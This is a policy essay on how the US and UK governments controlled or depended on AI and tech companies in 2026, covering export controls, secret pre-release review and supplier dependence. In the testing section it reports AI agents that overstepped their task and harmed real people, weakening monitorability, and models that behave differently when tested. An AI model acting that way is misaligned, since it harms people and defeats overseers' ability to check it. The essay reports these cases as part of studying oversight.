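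Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the order on 23 June. It argued in part that a model and its answers are informational materials, which a related law protects from control. A week later the government lifted the controls, which removed the most urgent reason for a judge to rule on the question.

Mythos 5 came back first, for "trusted partners" whom government agencies had chosen but not named. On 30 June the Commerce Department dropped all the controls, and by 1 July Fable was available to the public again. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, saw this as an attempt to "defuse the drama" after the ban had angered Europeans and deprived cyber defenders of a useful tool. But the official had spoken from the start of a few weeks, so the eighteen days could mean either that the government backed down or that it got the delay it wanted.

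### GPT-5.6 and approval by request

When Rozenshtein wrote in mid-June, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models, which made it easier to believe that officials were simply going after a company they disliked. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) thought OpenAI's next model settled whether Anthropic was a special case.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose identities it had shared with officials. Sam Altman told his staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). Officials reportedly thought the model was about as capable as the two Claude models they had restricted. OpenAI objected in a statement,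 quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

The government sent OpenAI no export-control letter, and the voluntary framework did not yet exist. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. That is an inference about OpenAI's motives, but a reasonable one, because a company that has just watched the government force a competitor to withdraw its best models will take a request seriously.

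This is the core of the claim that the United States now has de facto licensing, in which companies need government approval to release a model although no law requires it. The claim has support well beyond the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls an argument first made when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary programme would be involuntary in practice. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, has complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

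"Licensing" makes what happened in June sound a little more orderly than it was. A company that applies for an ordinary licence can read the criteria and can usually appeal a refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI could do neither. However, the models that officials intervened against had unusual cyber abilities, and all of them were allowed back within three weeks. Two interventions in one month could have been an emergency measure, so the government's later actions are better evidence that it meant to keep the power.

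### Rules that only some companies have read

The administration finished its framework by its deadline at the start of August and declined to say what was in it. The order required a classified cyber test but, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out, not a classified framework. A White House official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

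On 4 August officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Outsiders know about its contents mostly from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review by officials from several agencies, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employee access.

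Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt. Nolan writes that some companies that make them worry customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved, while others see an advantage in escaping the review. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text of the review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, relays their argument that keeping it secret entrenches the biggest developers while everyone else works without knowing what it says.

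The worry fits George Stigler's view that industries seek rules that keep newcomers out. But the review covers the leading closed models and leaves out many of the companies trying to catch up. OpenAI also publicly objected to needing approval. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is weak evidence of capture, although it would look stronger if it emerged that the large developers had asked for the secrecy.

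Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September, and later that month the two sides agreed on which records it was seeking. On 30 October the government refused to release any of them, despite that agreement (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of what the government is holding back, 60 pages in all.

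The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it, partly under a national security exemption normally reserved for classified information, and said disclosure could cause "grave damage". This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Either someone classified the framework later, or the official had spoken imprecisely. The government cited a draft executive order from May as the legal authority for the framework, and withheld that draft as well.

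The other 28 records are more revealing, even unread. They are messages to AI developers, nearly all emails, naming the trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The first dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, and the last from 17 September. The government therefore kept clearing individual customers for at least ten weeks after GPT-5.6 was approved. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal by early November. Several bills in Congress would give federal review of AI models a legal basis, but none had become law by early December.

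### Favouritism and the limits of the power

Secret approval makes favouritism easy to hide. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. A president might also delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in, or demand changes to a model's outputs before allowing its release. These cases are hypothetical, and the think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

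Rozenshtein is concerned because the government had already acted on disputed technical facts, without published standards, against a company that was still fighting it in court. Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. When Amodei proposed a blocking power, he asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", but the letter included none.

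Officials restricted an OpenAI model even though the company was on good terms with the Pentagon, which counts against the simplest version of this story. OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order, but the administration says Anthropic had first turned down a request. Outsiders cannot check whether the government would have treated the two companies alike if both had given the same answer, and this is the strongest reason to make the rules public.

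The June ban is about as clear as evidence gets that AI companies have not outgrown the American state. With one letter, based on a doubtful reading of the law, the government forced Anthropic, a leading AI company, to withdraw its best products worldwide within hours. Anthropic's main leverage was the damage a long ban would do to its customers and to confidence in the industry, which may have helped shorten the ban but did not prevent it.

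In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States has no trusted process for judging the security risks of such models, and so falls back on "blunt tools" such as emergency export controls and private pressure. If the government cannot tell which models are dangerous, it will sometimes stop the wrong one, and it may wait for a company to raise the alarm, as it did with Fable. Its power to stop models could also prove fragile, because it depends on companies continuing to comply with orders that a court might strike down.

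Forced withdrawal also works only on models that stay on a company's own servers. The government cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and several of the strongest downloadable models come from Chinese companies. The June order also did not stop Anthropic from using its own models, since its American employees could legally keep using both. The August framework reportedly limits employees' access during a review, but only when a developer has volunteered its model, and for no more than 30 days.

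## Whether government experts can check what AI companies know

Amazon, not a government tester, raised the alarm about Fable 5 in June. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are meant to find such problems themselves, and they examine frontier models, often before the public can use them. If these offices cannot check what a company tells them, officials may have to rely on the company's judgement as well as its facts.

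### Staff, money and legal powers

Britain's office, the AI Security Institute, is stronger. It lists funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of computing power in national research facilities. DSIT, the ministry that houses the institute and so has reason to praise it, calls it the world's leading government body for research on AI safety and security. According to the ministry's annual report for 2025–26, the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier AI developers.

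CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Its budget is small, though estimates differ. Members of Congress who asked for more money in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) wrote that Congress had allocated it $10 million. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) lists $11 million and a plan to raise that to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, as part of a request that would cut NIST's overall laboratory budget. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. It estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year, close to what Britain already spends, for the AI readiness work that the administration's AI Action Plan assigned to it.

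According to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the White House science director told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources, and Representative Jay Obernolte said it probably needs close to $100 million a year. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, a budget of $11 million would pay for 44 people and leave nothing for computing.

Those specialists are harder to recruit because AI companies pay much more than governments. The main US civil service pay scale stops a little below $200,000, while leading AI companies offer experienced researchers several times that in salary and shares. What the AI Security Institute offers in a job advert includes influence over how AI is governed, ample computing power, and access to several frontier models before their release. These may well matter to a researcher who wants to work on safety, but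 the companies supply the early access, so the institute's appeal to recruits depends partly on staying on good terms with them.

Neither CAISI nor the British institute can force a company to hand over a model. The British institute, a research organisation inside a ministry, gets its access by agreement. The European Union's AI Office does have legal powers to demand information from developers. congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) summarises a Senate bill that would give CAISI a basis in law and extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts until 2035. Testing under the bill would stay mostly voluntary.

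More money would not clarify CAISI's purpose, either. In March, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas, starting with spreading AI through the American economy and encouraging other countries to adopt American AI. The list also includes tracking competition with China and supporting the secure deployment of American AI, which could cover safety testing. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this does not prove capture, because elected officials may have chosen these aims without pressure from the industry. Still, an office meant to promote American AI has little reason to publish findings that would embarrass the companies making it.

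### How a pre-release test works

Before a test, the company and the government testers agree on what the testers may examine. The company usually keeps the model's weights and lets testers send prompts to the model on the company's servers. Testers can observe how the model behaves, but they need the company's help to study its internal workings. For a cyber test, the company may also switch off some safeguards so that testers can measure what an attacker could do after bypassing them.

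The testers then give the model tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. Their results depend on how much computing power they use, because a model that fails after an hour might succeed after a day. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a July briefing in which the institute warned that low-budget tests can underestimate a model's abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An office without enough money will therefore tend to overstate how safe models are.

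The company also influences how long the test lasts. The voluntary American framework allows up to 30 days, but a company could hand over a model only a week before its planned launch, and the testers would have to choose which dangers not to check. The company might also keep training the model after testing begins. The public would then get a version that no outsider had examined, unless the company gave the testers time to repeat their work.

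When testers report a problem, the company can fix it, delay the launch or go ahead anyway. The British institute can warn the company and ministers but has no power of its own to stop a release. In the United States, CAISI's parent department can use export controls, as it did in June. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) also examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. It does not name the models or give the reasons. If this is right, a bad test result can have serious consequences in the United States, but outsiders cannot see which results led to them.

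Publishing the results would let outsiders check both the company and the testers. In May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from the Office of Senator Ted Budd, cites a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that the White House had reined in CAISI as national security concerns grew. On 30 June Budd asked two White House officials to let CAISI resume publishing its evaluations, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on a model's cyber abilities could help attackers. But here the obstacle to publication seems to have been the White House rather than the companies being tested.

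### A test that went wrong and a warning about oversight

The British institute's work on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in 2026 shows that a government office can learn about a leading model without relying on the company's word. During one of the institute's cyber tests, AI agents running on the model took sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. The institute reported the incident in August. Its researchers then reran the scenario with details changed to find out what had caused the behaviour, and published their results in October. Anthropic accepted that the model's conduct was serious.

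The incident also showed that the institute had failed to contain its own test. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access, and began monitoring tests as they ran. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body, helped with the changes. The institute could resume most of its testing by 1 October, but it had gone several weeks without running its riskiest cyber tests, while the companies could keep developing models.

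In December the institute published a more worrying result about monitoring AI agents. Developers often use a second AI model to read an agent's actions and written reasoning and try to catch harmful behaviour before it does damage. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used the institute's tests of unreleased models and found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected. The institute had predicted this kind of decline in May, in a report that drew on interviews with 25 experts. The report also covered audits before release and investigations after an incident (AI Security Institute, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*).

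This doesn't necessarily give companies more power over governments, because developers have the same difficulty. They use similar monitors, and the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers cannot yet guarantee that their models will behave as intended. A government could demand every document a company holds and still not learn whether a model is safe, because the company may not know. But the company keeps the weights, so it has a better chance than the government of finding another way to check.

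Government testers at the institute can notice trends across the industry because they examine unreleased models from several competing developers, while each developer sees only its own. The institute would lose this advantage if the leading companies stopped cooperating.

### The weaknesses in encryption

The NSA, which makes and breaks codes, should be the part of the US government most able to keep up with AI companies. In the 1970s it already knew about differential cryptanalysis, a code-breaking method that academic researchers did not publish until around 1990. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best AI models by attacking them. But in late 2026, AI companies gave the agency new information about encryption.

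The companies had published some of this work before it became so sensitive. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that its researchers had found with the model Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

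Confirming such a discovery can take as much expertise as making it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone could verify the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and checking whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was a subtler speed-up. A computer-checked proof can help in such a case, but an expert often has to confirm that it proves the statement that matters. A government without such experts could therefore receive a company's discovery and be unable to evaluate it.

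On 2 December the NSA and two other federal offices warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. Officials said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA did not identify the affected systems, but it told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supported the move (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

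In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

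The companies did not mention a pause in their research, and the evidence for one comes from unnamed sources. A Reuters report, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two people who said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Google's work had almost stopped in November. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but he found it unclear whether every company had agreed. The evidence for the request is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that the companies complied is slightly weaker.

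The NSA was also reportedly considering permanent rules. Reuters's sources said researchers might need government security clearances for sensitive work, and the NSA might see significant code-breaking results before anyone else. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman came close to confirming part of the report when he said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided it should control who sees such work and when. He described encryption as a special case, so OpenAI's earlier objection to routine government approval may still stand.

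If the reports are right, the NSA wanted the companies to stop, and at least some of them did. The companies had more up-to-date knowledge of the weaknesses, but this did not give them the power to refuse. The agency knew enough to recognise the danger once the companies had described it, and after the June ban they also had reason to take its requests seriously. A pause of about two months gives little indication of whether the result will last.

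The government's ignorance mattered at an earlier stage because, according to the companies, it learned of their findings only because they reported them. Anthropic reported its findings while the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, was treating the company as a security risk. A less cooperative company might have said nothing, and officials could not have asked it to stop work they did not know about.

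The NSA may already have known of the weaknesses, a possibility Soghoian (2026) raises in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. He argues that the government's procedure for weighing secrecy against public safety favors secrecy, and he wants NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks into foreign ones, so unlike bank customers or hospitals, it can have reasons to keep a weakness secret. Giving the NSA more experts would make the government better informed but not necessarily make the public safer.

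Soghoian also thinks a pause will fail, because foreign AI companies will do the research that American ones give up. One Reuters source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause has used up most of the American lead, at least if Chinese researchers have been working on the same problems. But officials fear that China could steal the results of American research, and a pause leaves fewer results to steal.

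The US government tried and failed to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. It may find AI research easier to control for now. Encryption software was easy to copy, but VandeHei reports that the companies think breaking encryption would take a lot of computing power, which few organisations have. The government's advantage would fade as other countries gained better models and more computers.

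### Why drug and bank regulators can manage with less knowledge

Governments have long regulated companies that know more than they do. A drug company understands its product far better than the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does, but since 1962 American law has required it to show that a new drug is both safe and effective before selling it. The FDA can demand trial data, repeat the analysis and inspect the trial sites. The company cannot sell the drug until it settles the FDA's doubts, so it has a strong reason to share what it knows. An AI company that submits a model for voluntary testing can usually launch it while the testers are still unsure.

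Bank supervisors can examine a bank's books whether or not it is launching a new product. They also make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses that neither the banks nor the supervisors predicted. This protection has failed when supervisors trusted the banks too much. Before the 2008 crisis, international rules let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much shareholders' money they needed, and many turned out to need more.

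Even well-informed regulators can fail to act in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had found serious problems at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough. Government AI testers could make the same mistake, especially if ministers want the company to invest in their country.

Governments could borrow much of this for AI. They could make developers prove that a model meets a safety standard, punish them for hiding test results, and let inspectors in at any time. A gradual release, like the one OpenAI agreed to for GPT-5.6, limits the damage from undiscovered faults, a little like a bank's safety margin. None of these measures requires officials to know as much as the company, though they would need enough expertise to judge its evidence.

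The standard of proof is the hardest part of drug and bank regulation to apply to AI. Researchers can count how many patients recover in a drug trial, and supervisors can compare a bank's capital with its loans. AI developers and governments have no comparable measure of when a model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic and the White House lacked one in their dispute over Fable. If a law required companies to prove that their models were safe without saying what counted as proof, officials would still end up deciding case by case.

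AI models are also harder to test than drugs. A pill has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, but a developer can update a model after its review, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests. Independent researchers helped expose the deception by measuring the exhaust on the road. Testers of AI models can also study how they behave in ordinary use, but they need the company's records to do it.

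Drug approval also controls sales, so a similar system for AI would miss some of the risk. A drug company earns little from a medicine it cannot sell, but an AI company can use an unreleased model in its own research. Anthropic and OpenAI found the encryption weaknesses with unreleased models, to which a rule about sales would not yet have applied. Bank supervision is a better guide because examiners can ask what a bank is doing at any time.

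## Satellites and cloud services that governments cannot easily replace

A government can be unable to drop a supplier even when it understands that supplier thoroughly. The clearest case is SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which carries American astronauts and launches many of the Pentagon's satellites. Since February 2026 it has also owned xAI, the AI developer that makes the chatbot Grok.

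### The threat to retire Dragon

On 5 June 2025, President Trump and Musk quarrelled in public over Trump's tax bill, and Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would start retiring its Dragon spacecraft "immediately" (PBS, *Musk backs off threat to decommission Dragon space capsule*, 2025). He withdrew the threat a few hours later, after someone on social media advised him to cool off for a couple of days.

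Dragon was the only working American spacecraft that could take crews to the International Space Station, and one of two that could deliver supplies, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Threatens to Decommission Dragon Amid Feud with Trump*. Fortune's *Musk’s threat to decommission Dragon space capsule would leave NASA dependent* (2025) notes that without it, NASA would have needed Russia to get its astronauts there. NASA had tried to avoid relying on one company by hiring both Boeing and SpaceX in 2014. But Boeing's capsule developed faults on its first crewed flight ten years later and returned without its two astronauts, who came home on a Dragon.

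Four days after Trump and Musk quarreled, an official at the agency that manages federal purchasing asked the Pentagon, NASA and others for "scorecards" on their SpaceX contracts. The scorecards listed each contract's value and the competitors who could take it over, according to Investing.com's *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025). The stated aim was to find waste, but four people told Reuters that the White House wanted to be ready to retaliate against Musk. They put the contracts' value at about $22 billion (KSL's *White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say*). Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials concluded most of the contracts were too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cut.

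Both men gave way, but Musk's threat probably had little to do with the government's decision. He withdrew it before officials began their review, and they kept the contracts because they had nobody else to do most of the work, which is close to structural power.

SpaceX also needed the government, though for a smaller share of its revenue each year. Federal agencies supplied 25.2% of that revenue in 2023, 24.2% in 2024 and 20.9% in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). The 2025 share was about $3.9 billion. Retiring Dragon would have put at risk a NASA contract that Senator Elizabeth Warren valued at about $5 billion in a letter on the dispute, and the government could have barred SpaceX from new contracts. The government also licenses the company's launches and radio frequencies, so SpaceX had not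 outgrown the state.

After the quarrel, the administration looked for other companies to work on Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system, for which SpaceX had been the favourite (Futurism). But in May 2026 the Space Force gave SpaceX another $6.45 billion in contracts, according to *SpaceX awarded $6.45B in Space Force contracts ahead of IPO* (kamal, 2026). The award suggests that the government had not found a substitute within a year.

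### Who decided where Starlink worked in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, became essential to Ukraine's army soon after Russia's invasion in 2022. In July 2025, Reuters reported that Elon Musk had ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage in part of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022. The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* places the shutdown near Beryslav, where Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle Russian forces. RBC-Ukraine reports that staff switched off at least a hundred terminals. Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* reports that Musk feared a Russian defeat could lead to nuclear escalation.

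SpaceX called the report inaccurate, according to Particle's *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*. Musk had earlier denied a similar story from his biographer, Walter Isaacson, who wrote in 2023 that Musk had ordered Starlink coverage turned off in Crimea during a Ukrainian drone attack. Musk said coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent request to activate it. Isaacson accepted the correction.

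The Reuters account relies on three unnamed people, so the Kherson order is plausible but unproven. Musk's own account of the Crimea episode is nearly as important because, even though he says he switched nothing off, he still decided how far an army fighting with American support could reach.

The Pentagon then tried to take over such decisions by contract. In June 2023 it agreed to buy Starlink service for Ukraine. The New York Times reported that the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work. Those terminals were a little over 1% of the total in the country. In September the Space Force signed its first contract for Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said the military needed assurances that commercial systems would be available in wartime.

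A contract gives officials the right to decide, but SpaceX's engineers still run the network. If the engineers cut the signal during a battle, the government could punish the company afterwards, but that would not restore the signal in time. That threat should deter SpaceX, which earns a fifth of its revenue from the government. Ukraine has no such leverage over SpaceX. It also has to worry about Washington. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal. Musk denied that report too.

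### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. On 6 February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, because of the court's investigations of the United States and Israel. Such sanctions forbid American companies to provide services to the person named. In May, ICC staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Khan's British bank accounts were also blocked.

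Microsoft replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process "that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never suspended its services to the ICC. This confirms that Khan lost access but doesn't establish who cut it off. The British government treated the reply as a fuller denial than it was. When asked what the case meant for its own use of Microsoft products, the government answered that Microsoft had "strongly denied this action" and that further comment would be inappropriate (Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025)).

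In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further and told British MPs that disconnecting Khan was "the ICC's decision", not Microsoft's, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap* reports that the company later apologised to Parliament for an "inaccuracy" in this testimony. The correction makes it hard to blame the court alone. Microsoft probably had little choice, since American law punishes companies that serve people under sanctions.

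The pressure then spread from individuals to the whole court. On 18 August 2026 the US Treasury added the ICC's president, Tomoko Akane, to its sanctions list (OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation* (2026)). By late September the ICC was no longer using Microsoft's software. Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) describes this as the court's own precaution, while Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) reports that Microsoft ended the relationship. The Nieuws.nl account is supported by reports that the court had decided the previous autumn to move to openDesk, an open-source office package from a company owned by the German state.

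On 9 October the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court itself and gave American companies six months to end their business with it (Quell, 2026, *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*). Eight allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, protested. But a Treasury licence issued the same day lets American IT companies keep supplying the court with business software, with no end date, according to a Dutch newspaper report relayed by the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026, *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作*). If the report is right, the court can still buy American software, but only for as long as the Treasury allows it.

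SpaceX had power because its own government could not do without its services. Microsoft had no quarrel with the International Criminal Court (ICC) and probably preferred to keep it as a customer, but the US government exerted its power over the court through the company. As a foreign institution, the ICC had no vote in Washington and, in practice, no way to appeal.

### Four measures of how replaceable a supplier is

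These cases suggest four questions about any supplier: how much harm losing it would do, how long replacing it would take, how many rivals could do the job, and whose laws it must obey.

The first two should be considered together, because the total harm is roughly the harm from each month without the service multiplied by the number of months. Khan could open a new mailbox in an afternoon, so losing the old one was more embarrassing than disastrous. The whole court apparently needed about eleven months to leave Microsoft, and it kept working because the service continued while it prepared. NASA has waited more than a decade for a dependable second American crew vehicle, and would have to ask Russia for seats if Dragon stopped flying.

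A rival supplier shortens the wait for a replacement only if it is ready to take over. Boeing had a contract, a large budget and a capsule in 2025, but it could not have taken over the next crew flight. A rival also gives no protection against a government that both suppliers must obey. If the International Criminal Court had switched from Microsoft to Google, it would have been just as exposed to American sanctions.

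### AI models and the data centres that run them

AI models are easier to replace than SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes SpaceX as having few credible competitors, but xAI, the AI company it merged with, as "besieged by well-funded rivals". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed technology chiefs at 100 large companies and found that 78% used OpenAI and 44% used Anthropic, while very few used xAI (The Decoder). At least 22% therefore used both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a government could also use more than one supplier.

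The merger may make xAI harder to confront than its market position suggests. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) dates the takeover to 2 February 2026 and says that Musk will keep control of the combined company after it sells shares to the public. Semafor reports that he was to have 85% of the votes, and that Starlink made an adjusted profit of $7.1 billion in 2025 while the AI business lost $1.2 billion. Several countries had blocked Grok around the start of 2026 for producing sexualised fake images of women (Fortune, 2026). A government that wants to fine or ban Grok now faces a company that may run its satellite internet. There is no public evidence that Musk has used one business to protect the other.

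Governments depend more on AI models each year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 282 uses of generative AI at eleven agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. By February 2026, the Pentagon said more than a million people had used GenAI.mil, its AI platform. Many of them could go back to writing their own memos, but an intelligence unit that has rebuilt its work around one model would have more trouble doing without it. Officials expected to replace Anthropic's Claude in about six months, but that assumed another company was already cleared for secret work. Anthropic's own clearance had taken eighteen months.

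Data centres are harder to replace. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took a little over 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of the British market, and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. A customer that leaves has to move its data, rewrite software built for one company's cloud and retrain its staff, all without interrupting the service.

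Counting AI developers can overstate how much choice a government has, because it might hold contracts for three competing models that all run in the same company's data centres. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted services around the world, including the website of Britain's tax authority. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, told Milward that cloud services in Virginia had become "mission-critical" to parts of the British state.

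In May 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into Microsoft's office and business software (*Microsoft’s business software ecosystem*, 2026). The investigation could lead to rules that make switching easier. Microsoft argues that it faces strong competition in all the markets involved and that AI is increasing that competition (MLex). That may well be true of AI assistants, but a ministry with twenty years of documents and log-ins in Microsoft's systems would still find it hard to switch. More competition would also leave the fourth measure unchanged if the new entrants were American.

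### Governments that host the companies and governments that only buy

The United States buys from these companies and makes the laws that bind them. If Amazon refused to serve the Pentagon, officials could threaten its other contracts, go to court, or invoke the Defense Production Act. They could also turn to Microsoft, Google or Oracle, which are subject to the same laws. The main danger for a host state is a supplier with no ready rival, such as SpaceX, and the state's main remedy is to pay for a second supplier.

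A state that buys these services without building any of its own risks losing them if the company withdraws or if the company's government forces it to. Paying for a second American supplier addresses only the first risk. In June 2026, foreign users lost two Claude models because of a Commerce Department letter to Anthropic, which wanted to keep selling them. Lawfare calls the email case an "ambiguous precedent", which is fair given the conflicting accounts, but the June decision clearly came from the government.

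Having data centres on its own soil gives a government less control over cloud services than it seems to. Milward assured MPs that Microsoft's British data centres are "not on wheels", and a government can seize a building or forbid a company to remove its servers. But running a modern cloud depends on software updates, security keys and engineers, many of them in the United States, and the American parent company must obey American orders. Charlie Maynard, one of the MPs, suggested to Milward that the US government has "a much bigger stick" than anyone else.

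Microsoft has offered some protection. It promises to defend government customers in American courts, and sells a version of its cloud that can run disconnected for a time. In 2025 it also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. These measures would give a customer valuable time to move off Microsoft's systems, but would not let the customer stay for years on a system that no longer received security updates.

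Milward's broader argument was that Washington would harm itself by cutting off an ally, because technology is one of America's largest exports. Byrne pointed out that the same administration had threatened to invade Greenland. The October sanctions support both arguments. The United States tried to cripple a court that many of its allies belong to and defend, but it apparently exempted American software companies. The State Department explained that it often grants exemptions where they suit American economic and security interests. A large customer such as Britain is therefore probably safer than the ICC, though its safety would still depend on how Washington sees those interests.

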